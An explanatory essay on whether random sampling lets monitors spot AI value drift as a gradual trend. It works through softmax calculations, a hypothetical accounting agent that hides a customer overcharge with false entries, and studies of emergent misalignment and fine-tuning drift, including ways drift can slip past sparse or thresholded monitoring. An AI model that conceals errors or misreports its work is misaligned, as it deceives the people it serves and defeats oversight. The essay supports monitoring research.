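# Does random sampling make a shift in an AI system's values show up as a gradual trend?

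## The claim that sampling gives warning, and what it assumes

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance. Companies now run these models as agents, which read files, operate software and make decisions for people. *Value drift* is a change, after training or release, in what such a system's choices favour. For example, a bookkeeping agent that used to favour accurate accounts might start to favour flattering ones, although nobody asked for the change.

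Some fear that value drift could build up unseen for months and then reverse an important decision overnight. One reply is that random sampling makes this unlikely. If the agent picks its actions at random, with weights that depend on its values, then a shift in values should first cause a few bad choices and later more of them, so anyone counting the bad choices should notice in time.

### From scores to a choice

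Language models work with *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After the opening "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

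Before applying softmax, the program divides every score by a number called the *temperature*. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, which makes the highest-scoring token more likely. In the same toy case, "all" has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the procedure turns into *greedy decoding*, which always takes the highest-scoring token. Greedy decoding involves no chance, so in principle the same input always gives the same output. Jurafsky and Martin note that practitioners mostly avoid it with large models because the output is generic and repetitive.

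A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in a given situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, 1999) defines a policy as a set of probabilities, one for each action in each state the system can be in. Greedy decoding also fits this definition, as the extreme case in which one action has all the probability.

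Suppose an accounting agent is reconciling a company's books and finds that the company has overcharged a customer for most of a year. If the agent reports the error, the company must pay the money back. If it hides the error, for example by booking the difference under another heading, the company keeps the money and probably nobody notices. For simplicity, assume the decision comes down to a single token, "report" or "hide". Jurafsky and Martin use a similar simplification when they classify the sentiment of a sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The *margin* is the score for "hide" minus the score for "report". It is negative as long as "report" scores higher, and the threshold is zero.

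Real agents usually write out a lot of reasoning before they act, so the probability that an agent hides the error is the combined probability of all the texts that end with the error hidden. Nobody can add those up directly, but anyone with access to the agent can give it the same books many times and measure the *rate*, which is the share of runs in which it hides the error.

### How values can change after release

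*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) lists several ordinary causes of drift. Providers update their models without changing the name. Businesses fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples for a special task. Training also increasingly uses a model's own filtered outputs. Any of these can change a model's values without being intended to. In an experiment Kaplan summarises, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code and found it broadly misaligned on questions unrelated to code.

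An AI system's values could also shift through its memory, without retraining. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal imagine an agent that keeps notes over months of work. Sometimes it reflects on moral philosophy and deliberately revises its values. At other times its attitude to a subject such as democracy changes, and nothing in its records explains why. The scenario illustrates their Alignment Drift Hypothesis, that repeated modification generally makes an aligned system misaligned. They think the hypothesis is probably false for current agents. The thought experiment identifies a mechanism worth watching but doesn't show how common it is.

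Any of these could affect the accounting agent. The provider might release a new version, the employer might fine-tune the agent on past accounts that a previous bookkeeper had tidied up, or the agent's notes might fill with reminders that refunds upset the finance director.

Researchers measure value drift through a model's behaviour. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks, during training, the average probability that a model's answers support, oppose or stay neutral on a topic such as climate change. Kaplan measures the share of answers that fall into a category he has marked as aligned. "Values" here means tendencies in the distribution of a model's choices, and the argument that sampling gives warning requires only this definition.

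### The worry and the reply

Suppose first that the accounting agent acts greedily, always taking the action with the highest score. At release, "report" scores six points higher than "hide", and each month some mixture of updates and stored notes reduces that lead by half a point. An auditor who presents the overcharged invoice a hundred times a month sees the agent report the error every time for a year, by which point the scores are level. In the thirteenth month, the agent hides the error all hundred times. The scores changed by the same half point that month as in every other, but the auditor's earlier results gave no warning of the switch.

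Sutton and colleagues described the same behaviour in learning algorithms. When a program always takes the action with the highest estimated value, an arbitrarily small change in an action's estimate can determine whether the program takes it. They wanted to know whether such algorithms ever settle on a stable policy, and the sudden switches were an obstacle to proving that they do.

The reply starts from the fact that most language models sample their actions instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. While "report" scores higher than "hide", the agent still has some probability of hiding the error. That probability depends only on the margin between the scores and the temperature, and it grows as the margin shrinks. When the scores are level, the agent hides the error in half of its runs. If the rate starts near zero and changes continuously, it must pass through 1%, 5% and 20%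 before reaching one half. The auditor with a hundred runs a month would see an occasional hidden error, then several, and could halt the agent before it hid the error in most runs.

Here too Sutton and colleagues supply the mathematical core. If a policy consists of probabilities that vary smoothly with the system's parameters, small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in the policy. But they were not writing about values or monitors, and the step from their result to a warning is a reconstruction, which should not be pinned on them or on any other author. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

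1. The policy is random. In the situation that matters, both options have a probability large enough to show up.
2. The probabilities change continuously with the underlying values.
3. Somebody observes many samples of the relevant decision.
4. Drift is slow compared with the time that detection and correction take.
5. The rate reflects the system's values, and the system does not set it with the monitor in mind.

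All five have to hold together. If any one of them fails, the drift goes on as before and only the warning disappears.

### What the premises ask of a real system

Randomness seems the safest of these assumptions, because some providers no longer let customers switch it off. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* among the settings that this Anthropic model ignores. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes the error message that a GPT-5 model returns for any temperature other than 1.

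Even at temperature zero, outputs vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to the way servers process requests in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because the hardware rounds as it goes, a different order gives slightly different scores. This noise gives an auditor little warning, because in the one-token version of the accounting decision it can change the outcome only when "report" and "hide" have nearly equal scores, and by then the model is already about to flip.

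A more serious problem is that random tokens don't guarantee random decisions. An agent can phrase its memo differently in every run and still report the error every time. Temperature guarantees variety in the wording, but whether the decision also varies depends on how strongly the agent favors one option over the others. The randomness premise therefore has to be tested on agents that almost always make the same choice, because their probability of choosing the unwanted option may be too small to detect in any realistic number of runs.

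Continuity is easier to defend, but it doesn't guarantee a gradual trend. The result of Sutton and colleagues assumes a policy whose probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters. Softmax at any temperature above zero meets this condition if the outputs of the underlying network also vary smoothly. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* notes that small changes in parameters can have arbitrarily large effects on the distribution of actions. This is compatible with continuity because a continuous curve can be extremely steep, and an auditor who checks once a month can't distinguish a steep enough curve from a jump. Whether sampling gives warning therefore depends on how far the rate moves for a given shift in values, which has to be calculated.

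Experiments that change a model's values in measured steps test the calculated curve. In Kaplan's, the result depended heavily on whether the model used step-by-step reasoning. He fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and then asked it whether it would take resources or powers that its task did not require. With reasoning switched off, the share of aligned answers fell by about 15 percentage points when 50% of the advice was harmful and by about 30 points when 75% was. With reasoning switched on, the same models showed no detectable change at 50% or 75%, and a drop of about 9 points at 90%. He trained no model between 75% and 90%, so the data do not show whether that drop was sudden or steep but gradual. Testing only with reasoning on would have shown no change over most of the range, even though testing with it off showed the gradual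 trend that the reply predicts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a single output either shows a behaviour or does not, whereas the chance that a fixed query produces it, which they call the elicitation probability, is continuous. A gradual shift would therefore appear in this probability, and detecting it takes many samples. They also note that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. A tendency to hide one error in a hundred thousand would most likely not show up in a test of a thousand runs, but in wide use it would regularly produce hidden errors.

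Even a long record may be too noisy to show whether a model has changed. Kaplan asks whether a rise in a misalignment rate from 0.4% to 0.9% is a real change, since an unchanged model also answers differently from one run to the next. Deciding how many samples are needed to tell, and when the count justifies an alarm, is a statistical problem.

The samples must also cover the relevant decision. Ten thousand correctly formatted invoices reveal little about what the agent does when honesty costs its employer money, and a company may come across a large overcharge only once or twice a year. The claim that sampling gives warning is therefore hardest to support for high-stakes decisions that are too rare to count. An auditor can fill the gap with invented cases if they resemble the real ones closely enough. Stored memory adds to the difficulty, because when each copy of the agent has its own notes,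 runs of one copy are weak evidence about another. A 1% rate across a hundred copies could mean that every copy hides one error in a hundred, or that one copy hides every error and the rest hide none.

Whether drift is slow enough depends on how it happens. Notes accumulate entry by entry, but an update arrives all at once. When a provider replaces one version with the next, customers never use the versions in between, so they see one rate and then another, even if the probabilities would have changed smoothly across those versions. Kaplan cites two comparisons that show how much can change in this way. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences on several tasks between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations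 had reversed. A developer has an advantage over customers because it can save copies of the model during training, known as *checkpoints*, and sample from each one before release.

Clymer and colleagues concluded that gradual drift might be too slow to matter or might happen very quickly. In the populations of agents they simulated, the speed depended heavily on how many agents at the start were of a kind that rarely drifts. Experiments that sample a model repeatedly as its training continues can measure the speed of drift, and calculations of how long an alarm takes to sound can estimate the speed of detection. The premise is about how fast drift is relative to detection. Drift that takes a year to carry the accounting agent from honest to dishonest is slow if the auditor can run a hundred trials a month, but fast if the only evidence comes from real overcharges and the company finds two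 of them a year.

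## Calculating how fast the rate rises as values shift

The time a monitor has depends on how fast the rate climbs as the margin moves. For a choice between two tokens, the softmax function gives that speed exactly.

### The two-option rule

Let h be the score for "hide" and r the score for "report". At temperature T, softmax gives "hide" a probability of e^(h/T) / (e^(h/T) + e^(r/T)). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(h/T) leaves an expression that depends only on the temperature and the margin, d = h − r:

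p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the scores are equal, d is zero and p is 50%. At temperature 1, p is 10% when d is −2.2, 1% when d is −4.6 and 0.1% when d is −6.9. The graph of p against d is an S-shaped curve that approaches 0% on one side and 100% on the other without reaching either.

The rule is easier to work with in terms of *odds*, the probability that the agent hides the error divided by the probability that it reports the error. The odds equal e^(d/T), so their logarithm, the log-odds, is d/T. At temperature 1, each logit added to the margin multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the starting margin. The same holds if the agent has other options, such as asking the finance director, but p is then the share of "hide" among the runs that end in either hiding or reporting.

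Economists and statisticians knew this formula as the logit model long before language models existed. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, credits the two-option version to Berkson in 1944 and says a problem about choosing highway routes prompted his own work on the version with many options. In Access Magazine, he recalls building his models on psychological work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

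In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone proposed that each option has a fixed value for a person, that random noise is added to each value at the moment of choice, and that the person picks the option with the highest total. Luce's 1959 theory starts instead from a constraint on the choice probabilities. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that the two theories give the same probabilities if the noise follows a double exponential distribution. Softmax sampling is therefore equivalent to greedy decoding with fresh noise of this kind added to every score, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. The accounting agent hides the error in runs where the noise outweighs the score lead of "report".

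### Doubling time and width of the transition

Suppose the margin rises by v logits a week. While "report" is far ahead, e^(−d/T) is so large that the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and p is almost equal to e^(d/T). The rate therefore grows exponentially. It doubles each time d/T rises by ln 2, or about 0.69, which takes T ln 2 / v weeks.

The rate's proportional growth slows as it approaches 50%, but its weekly rise is largest there, at v/(4T), where v is the speed of drift and T is the temperature. After that, the curve flattens out. The log-odds are −2.2 at 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so the rate takes 4.4 T/v weeks to climb from 10% to 90%. This time is proportional to the temperature and inversely proportional to the speed of drift.

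Exponential growth keeps the rate low for a long time. McFadden also lists a linear model, in which the probability rises in proportion to the margin. Under that model, an agent whose rate rose from 0.1% to 50% over 69 weeks would pass 1% in the second week. Under the logit rule, it would take 23 weeks to reach 1%.

### The accounting agent at two temperatures

Suppose the accounting agent hides 0.1% of errors at release and its margin rises by 0.1 logits a week, a little slower than the half point a month assumed earlier. At temperature 1, the rate doubles about every seven weeks. It reaches 1% after about 23 weeks and 50% after 69. An auditor who raises the alarm at 1% does so 46 weeks before the agent hides half of all errors.

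At temperature 0.1, an agent that also starts at 0.1% reaches 1% after 2.3 weeks and 50% after 6.9 weeks. Its rate doubles about every five days. An auditor who runs a hundred trials at release and a hundred more each month would probably see no hidden errors at release, about 7 after one month and about 85 after two. The rate still changes continuously, but the monthly tests give only one reading between almost never and almost always.

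This comparison gives both agents the same rate at release, so their scores differ. A rate of 0.1% requires "report" to lead by 6.9 logits at temperature 1, but by only 0.69 at temperature 0.1. If both agents instead start with a lead of 6.9 logits and drift at the same speed, the agent at temperature 0.1 hides almost no errors for more than a year. In week 47, the agent at temperature 1 hides 10% of errors, while the agent at temperature 0.1 hides about 3 in 10 billion. Both still reach 50% in week 69, because the scores are then equal.

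| Rate of hidden errors | Temperature 1, lead of 6.9 logits at release | Temperature 0.1, lead of 0.69 logits at release | Temperature 0.1, lead of 6.9 logits at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | at release | at release | week 62.2 |
| 1% | week 23.1 | week 2.3 | week 64.5 |
| 10% | week 47.1 | week 4.7 | week 66.9 |
| 50% | week 69.1 | week 6.9 | week 69.1 |
| 90% | week 91.0 | week 9.1 | week 71.3 |

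Temperature therefore determines how long the shift is visible before the agent's preference reverses, but not when the reversal happens. Because the formula contains only the ratio d/T, making the gap between a model's scores ten times larger has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1. A provider therefore can't guarantee a gradual trend just by fixing the temperature at 1.

An auditor can also misread accurate rates by extending them in a straight line. At temperature 1, the agent's rate is about 1% in week 23 and 5.2% in week 40. A straight line through those two readings reaches 50% around week 220, three years late. Steady drift produces a straight line on the log-odds scale, where a line through the same two readings reaches 50% in week 69. McFadden describes a method of Berkson's that works this way, converting the observed share of each choice into log-odds and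 fitting a line to the results. The method needs many repetitions of the same choice, because log-odds calculated from a handful of runs are very unreliable.

### Evidence that influences add up in logits

The calculation assumes that whatever changes an agent's values moves the margin by a certain number of logits. Experiments in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) support this for two ways of influencing a model without retraining it. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether it would make certain statements, such as those typical of a psychopathic or narcissistic person. The model could answer yes or no, and they read the probability of each answer directly from its scores.

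One influence was a set of up to 128 earlier questions in the prompt, each with the answer the target persona would give. The other was activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's internal state. As the examples accumulated, the probability of an answer in character changed slowly at first, then rapidly at around 50%, and then levelled off. Steering changed how many examples were needed to reach a given probability. A statistical model that adds the two influences on the log-odds scale predicted the probabilities in conditions it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98.

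Because influences add in this way, the same one can look harmless or alarming in the accounting agent, depending on what came before it. Suppose the agent runs at temperature 1 with a rate of 0.1%, and a software update adds three logits to its margin. The rate rises to 2%. If the agent's accumulated notes add another three logits, the rate rises to 29%, and three more from any source raise it to 89%. An auditor who tested each change separately on the original agent would measure about 2% every time.

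The experiments also give reason to doubt that drift is steady. In the fitted model, the log-odds grow more slowly than the number of examples, so the hundredth example moves the margin less than the first. If stored notes act like examples in a prompt, each new note would move an agent's margin most while its memory is still short. The researchers chose personas that they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the results show the shape of the curve when a transition occurs but not how often transitions occur.

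### Tasks that take many steps

Real tasks often take many decisions, so an auditor who counts whole tasks sees a different curve from one who counts single steps. Suppose an agent must make ten false entries to hide an overcharge, and a single honest entry would expose it. If each entry is false with probability p, independently of the others, the agent hides the overcharge with probability p¹⁰. That probability is about 0.1% when p is 50%, 35% when p is 90%, and 90% when p is 99%.

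If the margin for each entry follows the running example at temperature 1, 10% of entries are false by week 47, but only one in ten billion overcharges is successfully hidden. The share of overcharges hidden reaches 0.1% in week 69 and rises to 10% within the next 14 weeks. The share of false entries took 47 weeks to rise from 0.1% to 10%. An auditor who counted only successful cover-ups would therefore miss more than a year of evidence and have less time to respond once the trend appeared. Auditors should count all false entries, including those in failed attempts.

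Other tasks fail after a single error. Suppose the agent processes invoices in batches of 1,000, and one hidden error makes a batch unacceptable. At a step rate of p, the probability that a batch contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. At the 0.1% step rate that the running example assumes at release, 63% of batches already contain a hidden error. Checking whole batches is a sensitive way to detect errors, because a step rate of one in 100,000 spoils 1% of batches. But the harm becomes common just as early, before the agent's behaviour on any single invoice looks unusual.

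Both formulas assume that steps are independent, but a language model's steps often aren't. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by inserting errors into the record of a model's earlier turns. It reports that the more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and that larger models did no better in this respect. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the tasks were a dictionary lookup and a running sum, and the effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

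Errors also tend to persist once they are in an agent's working record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the median run, the original fault occurred 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the runs. The sample contains only failures, so these figures don't show how often agents recover from a fault.

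If a false entry makes the next one more likely, the task rate moves back towards the step rate. Suppose the first entry is false with probability 10%, but each false entry raises the probability for the next to 90%. The agent then makes all ten false entries needed to hide the overcharge in 3.9% of cases, compared with one in ten billion if the entries were independent. Where one error is enough, clustering lowers the task rate, because the same number of errors falls into fewer batches. No one has shown that dishonest choices cluster as arithmetic errors do, but an auditor can check by comparing how often a false entry follows an honest one with how often it follows another false one.

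### When the metric creates the jump

The same arithmetic appears in a debate about *emergent abilities*, which are skills that small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer to an addition problem counts as right only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right with probability *p* gets an *n*-digit answer right with a probability of about *pⁿ*. As models grow, *p* can improve smoothly while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and his colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an approximation, since the digits are not really independent.

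"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports tests of GPT-3 family models on arithmetic problems. Scoring the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, instead of by whether the whole answer was right, turned the sudden jump in performance into steady improvement. Adding more test problems while keeping the all-or-nothing score showed that small models that had seemed unable to do the task performed better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics. One required the answer to match the target exactly, and the other gave full marks if the correct option had the highest probability and nothing otherwise.

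The highest-probability metric has the same kind of threshold as the greedy accounting agent, and the exact-match metric behaves like the example with ten false entries. The extra test problems are like extra audit runs, because a behavior with a rate below 1% will show up in a hundred runs only by luck.

Later work found limits to this argument. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice exams during training, measuring accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and another continuous score. All three improved only after the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes experiments by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web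 text. Sharp transitions appeared as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose, even though the researchers measured the loss, which is continuous. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes that whether a jump is real depends on the task and on the course of a model's training. So a smoother metric sometimes reveals an earlier trend, but in other cases there may not be one.

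Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, point out that alignment has no continuous, well-calibrated measure. In their experiments, a language model scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 and was reasonably coherent. Each test used 8 questions with 50 samples each, so a single answer could change the rate by a quarter of a percentage point. With such a cut-off, a model's average score can fall from 80 to 35 without changing its misalignment rate, if its answers vary so little that none scores below 30. Recording the average score alongside the rate would reveal the decline.

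*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case as a hidden score with a threshold, where the measured rate is the probability that the score exceeds the threshold. It recommends looking for continuous scores and for measurements inside the model that change before the visible jump. For the accounting agent, the obvious candidate is the probability of "hide". An auditor who could read that probability from the model's scores would see it rise from 0.1% to 0.2% without counting thousands of runs. This works only at the point in the text where the agent makes the decision, which can be hard to find in a long answer.

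### Single tokens that settle an answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such points, which they call *forking tokens*. They used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, on seven kinds of task, including arithmetic, general knowledge and story writing, with about 30 questions for each. For each question, they generated one answer and went through it token by token. Wherever the model had given another token a probability of at least 5%, they put that token in and let the model finish the answer 30 times. This showed how the likely final answer changed from one token to the next. The procedure took about a million tokens per question.

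In one case, the model had to identify an American actress born on a particular date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely result until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". From then on, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In a word problem about electricity costs, a single token changed the model's most likely answer, which was $3,528 after an opening bracket and $504 after "by".

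A statistical test for abrupt changes found at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to a set of exam questions and 27% of answers to school mathematics problems. It found none in a simple task about coin flips. Where the test found no abrupt change, the model mostly favoured the same result from beginning to end. Forking thus varies greatly with the task, and nobody has repeated the measurement on decisions about honesty. The researchers suggest that models with a hidden chain of reasoning might behave differently.

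At a fork, a random choice of wording determines the agent's decision. Suppose the accounting agent's memo can describe the difference as "timing" or as an "overcharge". The agent hides the error in 97% of runs after writing "timing" and in 1% after writing "overcharge". If it writes "timing" with probability f, it hides the error with probability 0.97f + 0.01(1 − f), which is 2% when f is 1% and 49% when f is 50%. The two-option rule applies to the choice between the words, so the overall rate follows the same S-shaped curve, between a floor of 1% and a ceiling of 97%. Drift can therefore show up as a gradual trend even when one word practically decides each run.

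However, the result depends heavily on where in the answer the auditor measures, because the model has usually committed itself by the end. In the actress example, an estimate of the model's confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last. Similarly, an auditor who measured the probability of "hide" after the memo had called the difference a timing matter would get nearly 100%, and one who measured it after the word "overcharge" would get nearly 0%. Neither number is the agent's rate, which the auditor can estimate only by starting each run from the beginning, before the agent has written anything.

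Forks also make greedy decoding harder to predict from a single margin. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes three mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using greedy decoding, solved only after researchers weakened a component that favours common words. On each problem, the altered and unaltered models wrote the same text up to one token and then diverged. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a change inside a model can reverse its final answer through a word that has no obvious connection with the result.

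### When the margin itself jumps

All these calculations assume the margin moves a little each week. Sampling adds noise to each choice, which spreads the switch from "report" to "hide" over a range of margins. At temperature 1, the rate rises from 0.1% to 10% as the margin moves from −6.9 to −2.2, and then to 90% as the margin reaches +2.2. A monitor gets its warning while the margin moves from −6.9 to −2.2, a distance of 4.7 logits. At temperature 0.1, the same rise from 0.1% to 10% takes less than half a logit.

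If an update moves the margin further than that in one step, the agent can skip the range. An update that takes the accounting agent's margin from −6.9 to +1 raises its rate from 0.1% to 73%, even with every token sampled at random at temperature 1. Taking more samples before the update would only have measured the 0.1% more precisely. Testing many different prompts may spread the transition out, because the margin can cross zero at different times for different prompts, but not if one update moves all the margins across zero together.

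The softmax formula converts a margin into a rate, but an auditor can't use it to predict whether the margin will change in small steps or large ones. That depends on how training, updates and stored notes change the model. If the margin changes smoothly, sampling at a high enough temperature produces a gradual trend that an auditor can see, but if the margin jumps, the rate jumps too.

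## Checking the claim against models whose values were changed in training

Researchers can observe how a margin changes during training by putting the same questions to each checkpoint, or saved copy, of the model. In each training *step*, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. A change that looks sudden over a whole training run may therefore have taken many steps. The numbers that matter for monitoring are how many steps a model needs to go from rarely showing a behaviour to showing it often, and how many checkpoints fall in between.

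### Opinions that moved before the first check

*Value Drifts* tracked models' opinions. The researchers narrowed 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries down to 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities over the 250 answers on each topic. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's estimates by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

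They fine-tuned four small models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a language model. Developers use both to teach models to follow instructions, and any effect on a model's opinions is a by-product, so the experiment is a reasonable stand-in for unintended drift.

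Fine-tuning on WildChat made the models much more neutral. In the smallest, Llama-3-3B, the average probability of a neutral answer rose by 38 percentage points on immigration and by 73 points on abortion. The researchers also calculated a *drift time*, the share of training completed before a value comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest level. For neutrality, the drift time was 9% on all 11 topics in Llama-3-3B and in both Qwen3 models.

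The figure is so uniform because the researchers saved a copy of the model only every 500 steps in a run of about 6,000. The 9% evidently corresponds to the first copy, by which point the model had processed 64,000 conversations. The measurements don't show whether its opinions shifted evenly over those 500 steps or almost entirely within the first 20. A monitor relying on these copies would have had one reading before the change and the next when it was nearly complete. Drift time is also a poor guide to warning time, because it records when a value reaches its new level, while early warning depends on detecting when it starts to move.

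In the Alpaca runs, the researchers saved a copy of the model every 100 steps (12,800 examples). Some changes were still nearly complete at the first copy, including a 15-point rise in Llama-3-3B's support for immigration. Others took longer. The same model's opposition to abortion fell by 25 points and reached its low around the fifth copy, so anyone monitoring the model would have had several readings during the fall.

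Before fine-tuning on WildChat, Llama-3-3B answered a question about abortion with an opinion. Afterwards, it began by saying it was an AI language model without personal opinions, and then listed arguments on both sides. This opening probably works like a forking token, because a model that has disclaimed all opinions is unlikely to give one in the next sentence. If so, these sample answers suggest that much of the shift consists of one opening phrase becoming more probable. We could then infer little from the shift about what the model would do if it had to make a decision about immigration.

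### The same data with different training methods

After fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on pairs of answers so that it learns to favour the better one, a step called *preference optimisation*. *Value Drifts* compares three methods for this step, PPO, DPO and SimPO. On two standard datasets, opinions generally moved less than they had during fine-tuning. The researchers describe the drift as minimal, although in one set of results SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, since the two answers in most pairs express similar values and differ mainly in style.

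A test of this explanation used 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supports a given value and one that opposes it. When training favoured the opposing answers, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's probability of opposing abortion by 90 points. With the same data, PPO raised it by one point and SimPO did not change it. When training favoured the supporting answers, DPO raised support by 84 points and SimPO by 43, while PPO again had almost no effect. PPO penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, and weakening that penalty allowed more drift. Knowing exactly which data went into an update is therefore not enough for an auditor to tell how far it moved the model's values.

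The DPO runs come closest to showing a gradual trend. On immigration, support rose by 53 points and was near its peak at the fourth copy. In the run that favoured opposition, opposition rose by 46 points and was near its peak at the fifth. A monitor would have had three or four readings during the rise.

However, the researchers also checked the DPO models more often. They saved a copy every 3,200 pairs, compared with every 64,000 conversations in the WildChat runs. An entire DPO run used about 28,000 pairs, less than half the number of conversations the WildChat models processed before their first check. If the checks had been as far apart as in the WildChat runs, the DPO results would also have looked like a jump.

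### Malicious answers within twenty steps

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, checked a model much more often. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on normal, mildly misaligned or strongly misaligned versions of medical or mathematical data. Every two training steps, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored its answers from 0 to 100 for malice, defined as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. It also scored them for *hallucination*, the tendency to make up facts.

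In the medical runs with misaligned data, malice first appeared at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the malice score had reached 31 in the mild version and 47 in the strong one. With normal data, it stayed near zero. If each run went through its data once, a step used about 18 examples, so the climb took roughly 70 to 110 examples. A monitor checking every two steps would have taken one or two readings during the climb.

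These numbers are average scores, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs. An average of 47 could mean that about half the answers were thoroughly malicious, or that every answer was moderately so. With such a score, the accounting agent might be hiding half of all errors completely or describing every error a little misleadingly. As the model became more malicious, the coherence of its answers to the prompts that tested for malice also fell by 25%.

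Hallucination (made-up facts) appeared earlier than malice, and Park and colleagues propose using it as a warning sign. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* puts the time between an early spike in hallucination and the emergence of malicious traits at about 18 to 22 checkpoints, which would be 36 to 44 steps at two steps per checkpoint. But hallucination rose from step 2 and malice from steps 14 to 16, a gap of only 12 to 14 steps, or six to seven checkpoints. The longer figure can't be the distance between these starting points, because malice had already reached scores of 31 to 47 by step 20. The distance between the peaks can't confirm it either, because hallucination peaked somewhere between checkpoints 10 and 30, and malice between checkpoints 15 and 40. A monitor should therefore count on at most six or seven checkpoints of warning.

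Even that warning depends on the subject of the training data. In the mathematical runs, the hallucination score rose above 60 while malice stayed below 1, so treating made-up facts as a sign of malice would have raised a false alarm. In the medical runs, the early rise may only mean that the model was learning to imitate bad medical answers. Park and colleagues didn't test whether stopping at the first sign of hallucination would have prevented the malice. An accounting agent that starts to invent invoice numbers deserves attention in any case, but it may be getting less accurate without becoming dishonest.

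### A fast rise and a misleading reversal

An auditor who finds a rising rate will want to retrain the agent and see the rate fall again. Rao and colleagues studied this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on harmful and harmless financial advice. They used about 6,000 questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. Some runs used the risky answers first, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Other runs began and ended with the safe answers. The eight test questions were all harmless, and the researchers sampled the model's answers at temperature 1.

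The share of misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training on risky advice began. After the researchers switched to safe advice, the share dropped within 40 examples, by the time they saved the first copy of the model in that phase. A second round of risky advice then had little effect. A brief correction seemed to have fixed the model and made it resistant to further training on risky advice.

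The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the training with new safe answers of similar length to the risky ones, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and models that had recovered could become misaligned again. They conclude that both the misalignment and the recovery depend heavily on superficial features of the data.

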